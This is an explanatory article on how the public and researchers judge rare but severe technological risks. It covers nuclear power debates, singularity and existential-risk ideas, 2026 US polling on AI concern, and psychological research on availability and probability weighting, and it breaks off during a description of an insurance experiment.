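# Public and scientific attention to rare but severe technological risks

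## What attention to a rare, severe risk means

A low-probability, high-impact risk is a harm that people judge unlikely in any given year but that would be very large if it happened. A nuclear reactor meltdown is the standard example. Others are a physics experiment with consequences outside the laboratory and the loss of human control over an advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these risks frighten whole countries for decades while others occupy only a few specialists, and the difference often has little to do with how many people the hazard might kill. Psychologists, political scientists and media researchers have tried to explain this difference since around 1970. AI is an odd case because large majorities of Americans say they are concerned about it when a pollster brings it up, but only about 1% name technology when asked an open-ended question about the country's main problem.

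Whether those Americans are paying attention to AI depends on what one counts as attention, and also on what one counts as a risk.

### Probability, size and expected loss

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), technical writers use the word "risk" in at least five ways. It can mean an unwanted event, the cause of the event, its probability, or the situation of someone who knows the probabilities when making a decision. It can also mean the expected loss, which is the probability of the event multiplied by its severity. This is now the standard meaning in many technical fields. Severity is usually measured in deaths.

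Suppose one technology has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill a million people, and another kills 1,000 people every year. The first has an expected loss of 1/1,000 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 deaths a year, the same as the second. But people would probably experience them very differently. Every year the second leaves bereaved families and adds to the death statistics, while the first kills nobody in 999 years out of 1,000. Someone who lived beside the first technology for 80 years would have a 92% chance of never seeing the accident.

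Small yearly chances add up. If the chance of an accident is *p* each year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one accident in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 0.1%, that chance is about 9.5% over a hundred years and 63% over a thousand. A hazard that sounds negligible per year can therefore sound serious over a century, so calling it "low-probability" means little without a stated period.

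The arithmetic also requires a known value of *p*, which is rarely available. Engineers know the failure rate of a familiar valve from long experience. For a new type of component, they have only expert estimates, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, need constant updating. Most of the risks that people argue about also lack a long record of experience.

A comparison of expected losses can show that a society gives a rare hazard too much attention as easily as too little. *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* (Linnerooth-Bayer, 1993) discusses the complaint that officials overreact to improbable but conspicuous dangers such as nuclear power and do too little about cars, diet and smoking, though most people who die early do not die in collective disasters.

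### Five meanings of concern

"Concern" in everyday speech covers at least five things: perceived probability, worry, issue salience, policy priority, and the money or effort people spend. Researchers measure each in its own way, and a hazard can score high on one and low on another.

Perceived probability is how likely a person thinks the harm is. Researchers measure it by asking for a percentage or a rating on a scale. Perceived probability and the judgement of how bad the harm would be together make up what the literature calls risk perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reasonably objects to this name, because it refers to attitudes and expectations, not to anything people perceive.

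Worry is an emotion, and survey researchers measure it by asking people how worried they are. In the World Risk Poll, 34% of people were very worried about severe weather, 32% about violent crime and 21% about harm from food (Lloyd's Register Foundation, *Thirty-four per cent of people worldwide worry about serious harm*). Sjöberg (1998), in *Worry and Risk Perception*, found only a weak correlation between worry and perceived probability, even when both questions concerned the same hazard. People can therefore consider a danger considerable without worrying much about it. Sjöberg's explanation is that rating a risk is more of an intellectual exercise, while worry is an emotional reaction.

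Issue salience is how readily an issue comes to mind, or how high it ranks, among everything else people care about. Surveys usually measure it with an open-ended question. The Weidenbaum Center's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* draws on answers from 10,492 people asked since 2023 to name "the single most important problem facing the country", without a list to choose from. Because respondents have to think of the answer themselves, this is a much harder test for an issue than a question that names it.

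Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argued that the "important problem" question mixes up how important an issue is to people with how far it is currently a problem. In his model, each person gives every issue a weight, and the weights sum to 1. Each issue also has a gap between what the person wants and what the person is getting. In the simplest version, the size of the problem is the weight times the gap, and the respondent names the issue with the largest product.

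An invented example shows how the question can hide concern about AI. A voter gives the economy a weight of 0.5 and AI a weight of 0.3. On a ten-point scale, her gap is 6 for the economy and 8 for AI. The products are 3.0 and 2.4, so she answers "the economy". If every voter were like her, AI would score zero in the poll, although they all cared about it a good deal and were more dissatisfied with it than with the economy. If the economic gap then shrank to 4, the economy's product would fall to 2.0 and every voter would answer "AI", even though neither AI nor their view of it had changed.

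Wlezien's data give the model some support. In American polls from 1973 to 2000, mentions of the economy rose when the leading economic indicators worsened, and mentions of foreign affairs rose with public dislike of Russia, his stand-in for threats to national security. Rewording the question does not seem to help. In *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, Jennings and Wlezien (2011) compared the usual wording with a version that asks for the most important "issue" and got strikingly similar answers, which still mostly reflected how bad things were. This puts a rare hazard at a disadvantage, because very little has visibly gone wrong before the accident, so the gap can stay small however much weight people give the issue.

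Policy priority is how strongly people want someone, usually the government, to act. In *Determinants of Priority for Risk Reduction*, Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther (2000) asked 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis and 150 people without that expertise about priority, worry, probability and the badness of various risks. Worry largely accounted for why some respondents wanted more action than others. Probability judgements in turn had a large effect on worry, and the experts' probabilities were lower. Worry and probability also largely accounted for why a single respondent wanted more action on one risk than on another. Because the evidence comes from questionnaires, people who already wanted action may have reported more worry to match. Still, the results suggest that giving people a correct figure will not change their priorities much if it leaves them calm. Friedman, a political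 scientist who studies Americans' divergent reactions to risk, questions whether voters would give issues such as climate change, pandemics and AI higher priority if they understood how much damage was possible, as many awareness campaigns assume.

Finally, attention can mean what people spend, whether in money, working hours or research grants. Budgets record some of this, and experimenters can measure the rest by having people make choices with real money. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports an insurance experiment in which participants faced very small probabilities of large losses. Many would pay nothing for insurance, while many others would pay surprisingly large sums. An average would describe almost nobody in such a group, and claims about what "the public thinks" need the same caution.

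The five are separate but affect one another. *Why Do We Worry When Scientists Say There Is No Risk?* starts from the fact that perceived risk can change while a hazard's probability and severity stay the same, and identifies salience as the missing factor. On that view, being reminded of a danger is enough to make it seem larger.

### Nuclear power and Starr's 1969 paper

Researchers developed these distinctions during a dispute about nuclear reactors. American nuclear authorities wanted to quantify the risk of accidents, partly to help regulate plants and partly, as Wellock recounts in *Safe Enough?* (2021), to persuade the public that the plants were safe. But an estimate of the risk is of limited use without some idea of how much risk people will accept.

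In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed using accident records to find out how much risk society accepts. He reasoned that society arrives at acceptable balances between benefit and harm by trial, error and correction. If so, the death rates that a society has long tolerated show what it finds acceptable, and an analyst need not survey anyone. Economists call this the method of revealed preferences. Starr's best-known result was that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also suggested that people use the death rate from disease as a psychological yardstick for other risks, and that acceptable risk grows with roughly the third power of the benefit, so that doubling the benefit makes eight times the risk acceptable.

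Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, cast doubt on Starr's numbers. They refitted his data and found that risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit for voluntary activities and about the sixth power for involuntary ones. Starr's involuntary curve had rested on four points, one of which he had placed arbitrarily. He had also valued electricity at about $1,000 per American per year, by asking what the economy would lose without it, but Otway and Cohen showed that an estimate from the industry's output gives at most about $100. Under a third-power law, a tenfold change in benefit means a thousandfold change in acceptable risk, which is as large as the whole gap Starr reported between voluntary and involuntary risks. Otway and Cohen accepted that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure seem to matter, but they doubted that anyone could derive an exact ratio from these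 data. They also noted that Starr himself had hedged his results more than many who cited him.

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg had earlier raised a different sort of objection in a *Washington Post* column of January 1970. Starr had estimated that each large conventional power station caused four deaths a year, and used that figure as a standard for nuclear stations. Lederberg calculated that an accident causing ten fatal cancers would meet the standard if it happened only once every two and a half years. He hoped it was unfair to take this as the considered position of nuclear safety analysts, but he thought the calculation addressed the wrong questions. It left out genetic damage and injury to the unborn, and nobody knew whether the fallout would cause five cancers or 500. He added that a householder who fears electrocution can pay for better wiring, but he was not sure where he could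 emigrate to escape a reactor accident.

Lederberg's point about wiring concerns choice and control, which a death count does not measure. Otway and Cohen made a related point about method. Accident records show the actual level of a risk but not how people saw it at the time, and the only way to learn that is to ask them. Psychologists began asking in the 1970s, just as the official American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was establishing expected loss as the technical meaning of "risk". At first many of them treated laypeople's answers as estimates, often poor ones, of the experts' number. Later work found that the answers also depended on things the experts' number had never included, such as control and a sense that someone was tampering with nature.

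### The technological singularity and existential risk

The extreme scenario for advanced AI comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could then design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good welcomed the prospect. He thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it.

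The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the name "singularity". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) used it for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress so fast that existing models of the future stop working. John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s, but Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge's version does not strictly require AI, because he listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

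He also predicted that the idea of the singularity would get more and more attention until it became commonplace, and that the event might still come as a surprise. Even if every government were in deadly fear of it, he wrote, competition would keep the work going, and people could at most influence the conditions under which the singularity began.

Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A conventional world war would not qualify, however horrible, because humanity could recover. The definition is less clear than it looks. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks, among other things, whether the loss should be one of potential or of expected value.

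The singularity and human extinction are overlapping but distinct ideas. Vinge counted extinction among the possible results of a singularity, but he could also picture a universe full of "benevolent gods". An engineered pandemic could end humanity without an intelligence explosion. AI risk in general is broader still, since it includes fraud, lost jobs and faulty medical advice, none of which requires a machine smarter than its makers. Pollsters seldom ask about the singularity by name, so most evidence of how the public regards it is indirect. It comes from questions about AI as a whole, superhuman AI or extinction, and people who say they worry about AI may be thinking of other risks, such as losing their jobs.

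People disagree about whether the risk from advanced AI is "low-probability" or "distant." Researchers' estimates of the chance that it ends in catastrophe run from far below 1% to well above 10%. Some of that spread may come from using different time periods, since 0.1% a year and 9.5% a century can describe the same hazard. Most of it is real disagreement, and there are no past cases to settle it. The accumulation formula also fits poorly, because a singularity would happen once and the danger would be concentrated around that date rather than spread evenly over a century. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, but none was. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

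## What polls show about concern over AI and other issues

In American polls from May to October 2026, the share of people who care about AI ranged from below 1% to 73%. The range is this wide because the pollsters asked different questions, not because opinion changed that much in five months. Some polls named AI and asked how people felt about it, some made people choose between AI and other issues, and some asked people what was wrong with the country without suggesting answers.

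### When the pollster names AI

The 73% comes from a national poll by Quinnipiac University in Connecticut. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Pollsters asked respondents how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.

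The question did not specify how AI might threaten survival. When the same pollsters asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Someone who fears that a hostile government will use AI to design a weapon could be "very concerned" about human survival without expecting AI to escape human control, so the 73% should not be read as the share of Americans who fear a singularity.

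Quinnipiac had people pick the greater of two worries, so the 33% who chose autonomous AI may not include everyone who fears it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a poll from the same month, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Harming people is much less severe than threatening the species, so the two results are compatible.

Both polls also found support for slower development. CBS News describes the public as optimistic about scientific advances from AI, worried about jobs, and keen to slow the technology down without stopping it. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% of respondents chose slowing down, and another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Support for independent safety standards was 86%, even though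 respondents were told that the standards might slow development.

People also rate AI highly as an economic worry. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 3,554 adults from July 6 to 12. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, compared with 56% for the price of petrol, 54% for the price of electricity, 44% for the difficulty people who want jobs have finding work, and 18% for the stock market.

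In polls, far fewer people worry about their own jobs than about what AI may do to humanity or the economy. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year before. These were separate polls with different wording, and Saad's figure covers only workers but includes all kinds of technology. Still, those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

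### When people name the problem themselves

Every month the polling company Gallup asks a sample of Americans: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Interviewers write down the answers without offering a list of options, and Gallup sorts them into categories. People may name more than one problem, which is why the percentages added up to 133% in September 2026.

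Gallup has no separate category for AI. The nearest one, "advancement of computers/technology", was at 1% in April, August and September 2026 and below 0.5% in March, May, June and July. Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026) describes the July survey as telephone interviews with 1,200 adults, so a result below 0.5% that month is equivalent to fewer than six people.

The samples are too small to show whether the 1% in August and September is the start of a rise. Gallup gives a margin of error of four percentage points, which applies to answers near 50%. For an answer that 1% of people give, the same sample size and weighting produce a margin of roughly 0.8 points, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as 0.2% or as high as 1.8%. A survey of this size therefore can't distinguish "below 0.5%" from "1%".

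The category can overstate or understate concern about AI. It probably includes people who have social media or surveillance in mind, which would make the figure for AI alone even lower. It also misses people who answer "jobs" because they expect a chatbot to replace them, since they are counted under unemployment. That undercount cannot be large, because only 1% of respondents named unemployment or jobs in September. Even if all of them were thinking of AI, the combined figure would be about 2%, or just under 3% after allowing for rounding.

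In September, 30% of respondents named the government or poor leadership as the most important national problem, 13% named inflation and the cost of living, 11% the economy in general, 10% immigration and 7% war in the Middle East. Other possible sources of global catastrophe were named about as rarely as technology. Together, pollution, the environment and climate change were named by 1%, and war in general, including fear of war, by 2%. Diseases and viruses were below 0.5%, as were the situations with Russia and with China. Because the question was about national problems, the answers do not show which danger people think is most likely to end humanity. But AI's 1% is ordinary for a hazard of this kind, so it would be a mistake to explain it by something peculiar to AI.

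Even large and immediate problems can score low on this question. In February 2009, during the financial crisis, 86% of Americans named an economic problem. In July 2020 only 9% did, although about one American worker in ten was unemployed. Americans probably still cared about the economy, but they had other concerns too, and the question allows only one or two answers.

In July, Pew Research Center asked registered voters an open-ended question about which one issue they would most like to hear congressional candidates in their district discuss. *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) lists every answer that reached 4%. Economic issues totaled 29%, government ethics and reform 9%, immigration 7%, healthcare 5%, and foreign policy and President Trump 4% each. AI did not reach 4%.

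In the same survey, 49% of all adults were very concerned about AI's role in the economy when Pew raised it, but fewer than one in 25 registered voters put AI first when they had to think of an issue themselves. This is the cleanest comparison available, because the pollster and date are the same and the respondents largely overlap. Registered voters made up 2,779 of the 3,554 people in the sample.

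### When AI competes with other issues

That gap may exist because people don't think of AI until someone mentions it, or because they do think of it but consider other things more important. Pollsters can tell these explanations apart by including AI in a list of issues, since the list reminds every respondent of it.

Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) used such a list. The progressive polling group asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts from May 5 to 14 which issue Congress should make its top priority. AI was on the list, and 1% chose it, the same figure Gallup gets without a list. Battleground voters are not a national sample, and choosing Congress's top priority is not quite the same as naming the country's worst problem. Still, the result is strong evidence against the idea that forgetting explains most of the gap.

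AI's 1% on Navigator's list does not prove that Americans are indifferent to it. Housing also drew 1%, and the conflict with Iran drew 2%, yet Daniller and colleagues found two months later that large majorities of Americans were very concerned about the cost of housing. Housing's 1% probably understates its importance more than AI's does, because some people who struggle with rent may have picked a broader item about prices.

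Poll results look different when people can pick more than one issue. The AP-NORC poll, which the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC, surveyed 1,119 adults from October 8 to 12, shortly before the midterm elections. EconoTimes reports that 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote. That is a large share of adults, though the economy reached 85%, the cost of living 84%, health care 69% and the war with Iran 64%. In May, Navigator had found only 2% for the Iran war. The war may well have become more prominent in between, but most of the increase must come from letting people choose several issues.

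In Gallup's pre-election survey of registered voters, conducted October 1 to 19, 30% called the construction of data centers extremely important to their vote for Congress, as EconoTimes also reports. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as the top issues, with the war at 47%. Data centers are large buildings full of computers, many of which now run AI, and they use a lot of electricity. Quinnipiac found that 72% of Americans would oppose one in their own community. Such opposition has more to do with land and power bills than with human extinction, so the 30% is weak evidence of concern about catastrophic risk.

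In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staff, 6% expected AI or data centers to be among voters' three most important issues in November, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living. Democratic and Republican staff gave similar answers on AI (7% and 5%). If lawmakers prioritize the issues they think will decide elections, these low rankings matter more to policy than the 73%.

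The table sets the main results side by side, from the question that leaves least room for AI to the one that leaves most.

| What people had to do | Poll | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Name the country's most important problem | Gallup, September | 1% (all technology) |
| Choose one top priority from a list | Navigator Research, May | 1% |
| Choose their two top issues | The Argument, May–June | 6% |
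| Say which issues are among the most important to their vote | AP-NORC, October | 35% |
| Rate their concern about AI's role in the economy | Daniller and colleagues, July | 49% very concerned |
| Rate their concern that AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |

The polls covered different populations over several months, and the last two questions named particular harms, so the figures do not form a precise scale. But their order makes sense, because more people express concern about AI when a question lets them express concern about more issues at once.

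### Voters who expect extinction

The third row comes from an online magazine, The Argument, which polled 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3. It is the most revealing of these polls because it measured belief and priority in the same people. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction from AI was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

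Of the voters polled, 27% thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so but did not rank AI in their top two issues. The remaining 2% thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two, which is 2 out of 27, or about 7% of those who thought extinction likely. Among all voters, 6% ranked AI in their top two. Among the 73% who did not think extinction likely, 4 out of 73, or about 5%, did.

Believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to have made almost no difference to whether a voter treated it as a leading issue. If the two were unrelated, 27% of the 6%, or 1.6% of voters, would have been in both groups by chance, and the reported overlap is 2%.

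Rounding makes this estimate imprecise. A published 27% could be anything from 26.5% to 27.5%, and a published 25% anything from 24.5% to 25.5%. The overlap could therefore be between 1% and 3%, and the share of believers who ranked AI highly between 4% and 11%. At 11%, believers would be about three times as likely as other voters to rank AI highly, while at 4% they would be less likely to do so. Even allowing for rounding, at least about nine in ten believers left AI out of their top two.

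The data do not support the claim in Jain's title that these voters "don't care". A voter who could choose only two issues and picked the cost of living and health care might have ranked AI third. The AP-NORC result suggests that many people would have included AI if they could have named more issues. It is fairer to say that a quarter of voters expected AI to end humanity and still considered at least two other issues more pressing.

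Ordinary expected-loss reasoning would lead someone who thinks extinction is likely to rank it far above petrol prices. One possible reason voters don't is timing. Jain's account attaches no date to the extinction belief, and a voter may expect AI to cause extinction in a later century but have rent due this week. She may also think Congress can do nothing about it, which would make it a poor basis for a vote. Some respondents may also have said "likely" without meaning much by it.

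Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He points out that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI so far. This comparison between industries fits his explanation, but voters may have had other reasons to protect those two. It also concerns jobs, which AI can affect gradually, whereas extinction would have no such early effects for voters to notice.

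### How wording raises or lowers the figures

The gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and The Argument's 27% arises partly because the polls asked different questions. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned that future AI "could potentially" threaten survival, while The Argument asked whether extinction was likely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can consistently tell one pollster that she is very concerned and the other that extinction is unlikely. A low-probability, high-impact risk ought to produce many such respondents.

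In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% said it would do more good. Since 73% were concerned about humanity's survival, at least 20% of the sample had that concern without expecting AI to do them more harm than good from day to day. These people may regard AI as a useful or harmless tool that carries some chance of disaster. They may also have answered "somewhat concerned" because it seemed the polite response to a question about the end of humanity.

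Agreement bias, or acquiescence, is the tendency to go along with whatever a survey question proposes. It distorts results most when respondents must agree or disagree with a statement, because a person with no real view can simply agree. Quinnipiac's question was better because it offered two levels of concern and two of unconcern, but it still introduced a frightening possibility and gave no reason to doubt it. Some of the 35% who were "somewhat concerned" had perhaps never considered the matter before the interview. The 38% who were very concerned are a safer measure of people with a definite worry, though the question's framing may have affected them too.

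Agreement bias may have inflated the 73% figure, but it cannot explain all of the widespread unease about AI. Quinnipiac's question about the pace of AI development made people choose among four courses of action, so there was no single statement to agree with, and 77% chose to slow down or stop. The question about harm and good also offered two sides, and a clear majority chose harm, 53% to 34%.

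It is harder to say how firm that unease is. Many people have not connected AI with the rest of their politics. In a Pew survey, 51% of adults said they agreed with neither party on AI policy. That could mean they had no opinion, disliked what both parties proposed, or did not know what the proposals were. In a live discussion of The Argument's poll, the magazine's editor, Jerusalem Demsas, said that the public was still forming its opinions and that none of them were stable. Jain agreed that it was too early to know the political consequences.

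However, Quinnipiac's question about harm and good produced nearly the same answers in September as in March, whereas people with no opinion might be expected to give different answers each time. Stable totals do not prove that individuals kept the same opinion, because as many people may have moved from "harm" to "good" as moved the other way. Only a survey that questions the same people each time, rather than a new sample, can rule that out.

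The open question, on the other hand, can understate concern about AI. Gallup asks about the problem facing "this country today", but extinction through AI would be a problem for every country, and most people who fear it place it in the future. Someone seriously afraid of what AI may become in 2040 can honestly answer "inflation". Quinnipiac asked specifically about future systems. Because the two questions differ in period and scope as well as in whether they mention AI, the difference between their percentages does not measure the effect of prompting alone.

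Wlezien's model of importance and dissatisfaction also predicts that few people will name a harm that has not yet happened when asked the open question. But the model cannot explain why so few voters picked AI in The Argument's poll, which asked them to choose their top issues rather than describe the current state of the country. The low ranking there seems to reflect a real judgement about priority.

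These polls surveyed only people in the United States, and several included only registered or likely voters. They provide little evidence about how people elsewhere rank AI, particularly where the midterm campaign, the war with Iran and American prices are not among people's main concerns.

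## How memory, experience and small probabilities shape judgement

When pollsters ask whether AI could threaten human survival, people have no past cases to judge from. Even for familiar dangers, few people look up the figures. They use memory and imagination to judge how likely the harm is, then decide how much a small chance should matter. Psychologists have studied both steps for about fifty years, often with word lists, coloured chips and small sums of money. Some findings suggest that people will exaggerate the risk of a rare catastrophe, and others that they will ignore it.

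### Judging by what comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, asked 152 people whether K, L, N, R and V each appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people judged first place more likely for most of them. The median estimate for every letter was that it came first twice as often as third, whereas K actually comes third about twice as often as first. Tversky and Kahneman argued that words beginning with K come to mind more easily than words like "make", and that people take this ease as a sign of frequency, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic.

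In another of their experiments, people heard a recording of 39 names, 19 of them belonging to famous people of one sex and 20 to less famous people of the other. Of 99 listeners, 80 wrongly thought the sex with the famous names was more numerous. A separate group tried to recall the names, and on average wrote down 12.3 of the 19 famous names but only 8.4 of the 20 others.

Judging how common something is by how easily it comes to mind usually works, because common things tend to be easier to remember. It misleads when something is memorable because it is famous or vivid rather than common.

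In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues looked for similar errors in judgements of real dangers. In one experiment, they gave 74 people a list of 41 causes of death and asked how many Americans each killed in a year. To give them a sense of scale, they told 40 of them that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 a year, and the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. The table shows some of the first group's answers. The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high guesses.

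| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

People overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. Heart disease killed 369,000 times as many Americans as botulism, but the average estimates differed by a factor of only 68. Availability could explain this if people recall a similarly small number of cases for every cause. So could anchoring, which means starting from a number and adjusting it too little. Consistent with anchoring, the group that heard the figure of 50,000 gave higher estimates than the other group for 34 of the 41 causes.

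Compared with the general trend for causes of similar frequency, the estimates were high for homicide, floods and tornadoes and low for diabetes, asthma and stroke. In this literature, "overestimated" often means only that an estimate was high relative to such a trend. The average estimate for homicide, for example, was less than half the true number, but it was four times the estimate for diabetes, which killed twice as many people. Lichtenstein and colleagues told 30 students that memorable and well-publicized deaths tend to seem more common than they are, but these students judged no better than 22 others who had heard no warning.

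The evidence that people overestimate dramatic deaths because newspapers report so many of them is weaker than many textbooks suggest. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, analysed the original American estimates from 1978 together with two later sets from Germany and Switzerland. People overrated dramatic causes relative to quiet ones only in the American data, and the combined data favoured no such difference by about seven to one. The number of deaths from each cause that people could recall among those they knew did predict their estimates. Pachur suggests that people still rely on availability, judging frequency by the cases they remember, but trust cases from their own lives more than those from the media. He also notes that these findings concern estimates of frequency, and that worry may work differently.

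People can't remember examples of a catastrophe that has never happened, such as an AI takeover, so they have to imagine one. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people then try to construct a story leading from the present to the event. The event seems impossible or very unlikely if no reasonable story comes to mind, and probable if one compelling story does. For example, they said that watching a film about an accidental nuclear war makes such a war seem more likely. This part of their theory was conjecture, since all ten of their experiments used questions with known answers.

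If they were right, availability predicts that people will neglect an unprecedented catastrophe when no story about it comes to mind and be alarmed when one does. This may explain part of the gap between polls that mention AI and those that ask people to name a problem themselves, but not all of it, since hardly any voters chose AI even from Navigator Research's list.

### What experience leaves out

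People also learn about hazards from experience. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. Parents read that figure on a website. Doctors know it too, but they have also vaccinated many children and seen almost no seizures, so parents and doctors may disagree about the vaccine even though they accept the same statistic.

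Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 students choices between gambles for small amounts of real money. Half the students read a description of the probabilities and payoffs. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see the outcome, before making one choice that counted. In one problem, the options were a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32 points. Of those who read the description, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled the buttons. Across six such problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Each difference was in the direction expected if people who learned from experience gave the rare outcome too little weight.

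Small samples explain much of this. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times in total, and a person who samples a gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs 10% of the time. Among the 25 students who sampled the gamble with the 32-point loss, 12 saw the loss less often than its true probability implied. All 12 chose to gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Students also gave more weight to recent draws than to earlier ones, which tends to reduce the weight of rare events because they usually haven't happened recently.

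The same arithmetic applies to hazards outside the laboratory. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and the years are independent, a person has about a 74% chance (0.99^30) of going 30 years without seeing it. Someone who does see it in that time will have experienced it at a rate of at least once in 30 years, more than three times the true rate. If everyone judged the risk purely by personal experience, most people would estimate it at zero and the rest at 3% or more. The average across many people with separate experiences would be the correct 1%, even though every individual estimate would be wrong.

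For some hazards, people can make up for their limited personal experience by comparing notes. House fires mostly strike one household at a time, so a hundred families who have each lived somewhere for 30 years have 3,000 years of experience between them. If each house has a 1% chance of fire a year, they would remember about 30 fires. But a flood that covers a whole town gives all its residents the same history, so they learn nothing more by talking to their neighbours. In the extreme case of a global catastrophe, all of humanity shares one history, so a thousand experts who have never experienced one have learned no more from experience than a single expert has.

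Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, defend the view that people underweight rare events even beyond what sampling error explains. They respond to Fox and Hadar, who argued in 2006 that someone who never draws the rare outcome is not really underweighting it, because as far as that person knows it does not exist. On Fox and Hadar's view, sampling error accounts for the apparent underweighting, and no new psychological explanation is needed. For a hazard that strikes once a century, the dispute makes little practical difference, since either account explains why residents who have gone 30 years without a disaster do not prepare.

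People know of a possible AI catastrophe only from description, but more than a billion people also have direct experience of using AI, usually without disaster. If they treat that experience as a sample of how AI behaves, their concern may fall. This would be a poor inference about a future machine that can escape human control, because using today's chatbots does not show how that machine would behave.

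### How a 1% chance comes to count as 4%

In prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, a person choosing between risks multiplies the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability. The weight measures how much the outcome influences the choice, which may differ from how likely the person believes it to be. Someone can therefore know that a loss has a 1% chance and still act as though the chance were higher. This overweighting differs from the errors about botulism and heart disease, where people had the numbers wrong.

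In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman proposed a formula for the weight:

w(p) = p^*g* / (p^*g* + (1 − p)^*g*)^(1/*g*)

Here *p* is the stated probability and *g* is a number that researchers estimate from people's choices. If *g* is 1, the weight equals the probability. Tversky and Kahneman estimated *g* at 0.69 for losses. For a 1% chance of a loss, the top of the fraction is 0.01^0.69, or 0.0417. Adding 0.99^0.69, or 0.993, gives 1.035, and raising that to the power 1/0.69 gives 1.051. The weight is 0.0417 divided by 1.051, or about 0.04, so a 1% chance counts as about 4%. A 99% chance counts as only about 94.5%.

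The formula implies that the smaller a probability is, the more people exaggerate it. A chance of one in 1,000 counts for about 8 times its value, and a chance of one in a million for about 72 times. Both figures are extrapolations, because Tversky and Kahneman's gambles went no lower than 1%, and one in a million is 10,000 times smaller than that. The theory also has critics within the usual range of probabilities. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, Harrison and Swarthout conclude from their own experiments that it must explain choices much better if economists are to take it seriously.

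### Why many people pay nothing

The most that someone will pay for insurance against a loss is a direct measure of how much weight they give it. McClelland, Schulze and colleagues (1987), in *Risk Communication for Superfund Sites*, tested this as part of their research on American hazardous-waste sites. They put 99 white poker chips and one red chip in a bag while the participants watched. Drawing the red chip would cost a participant $40 of real money, which the experimenters had supplied, and participants could bid for insurance before each draw. The expected loss was 1% of $40, or $0.40.

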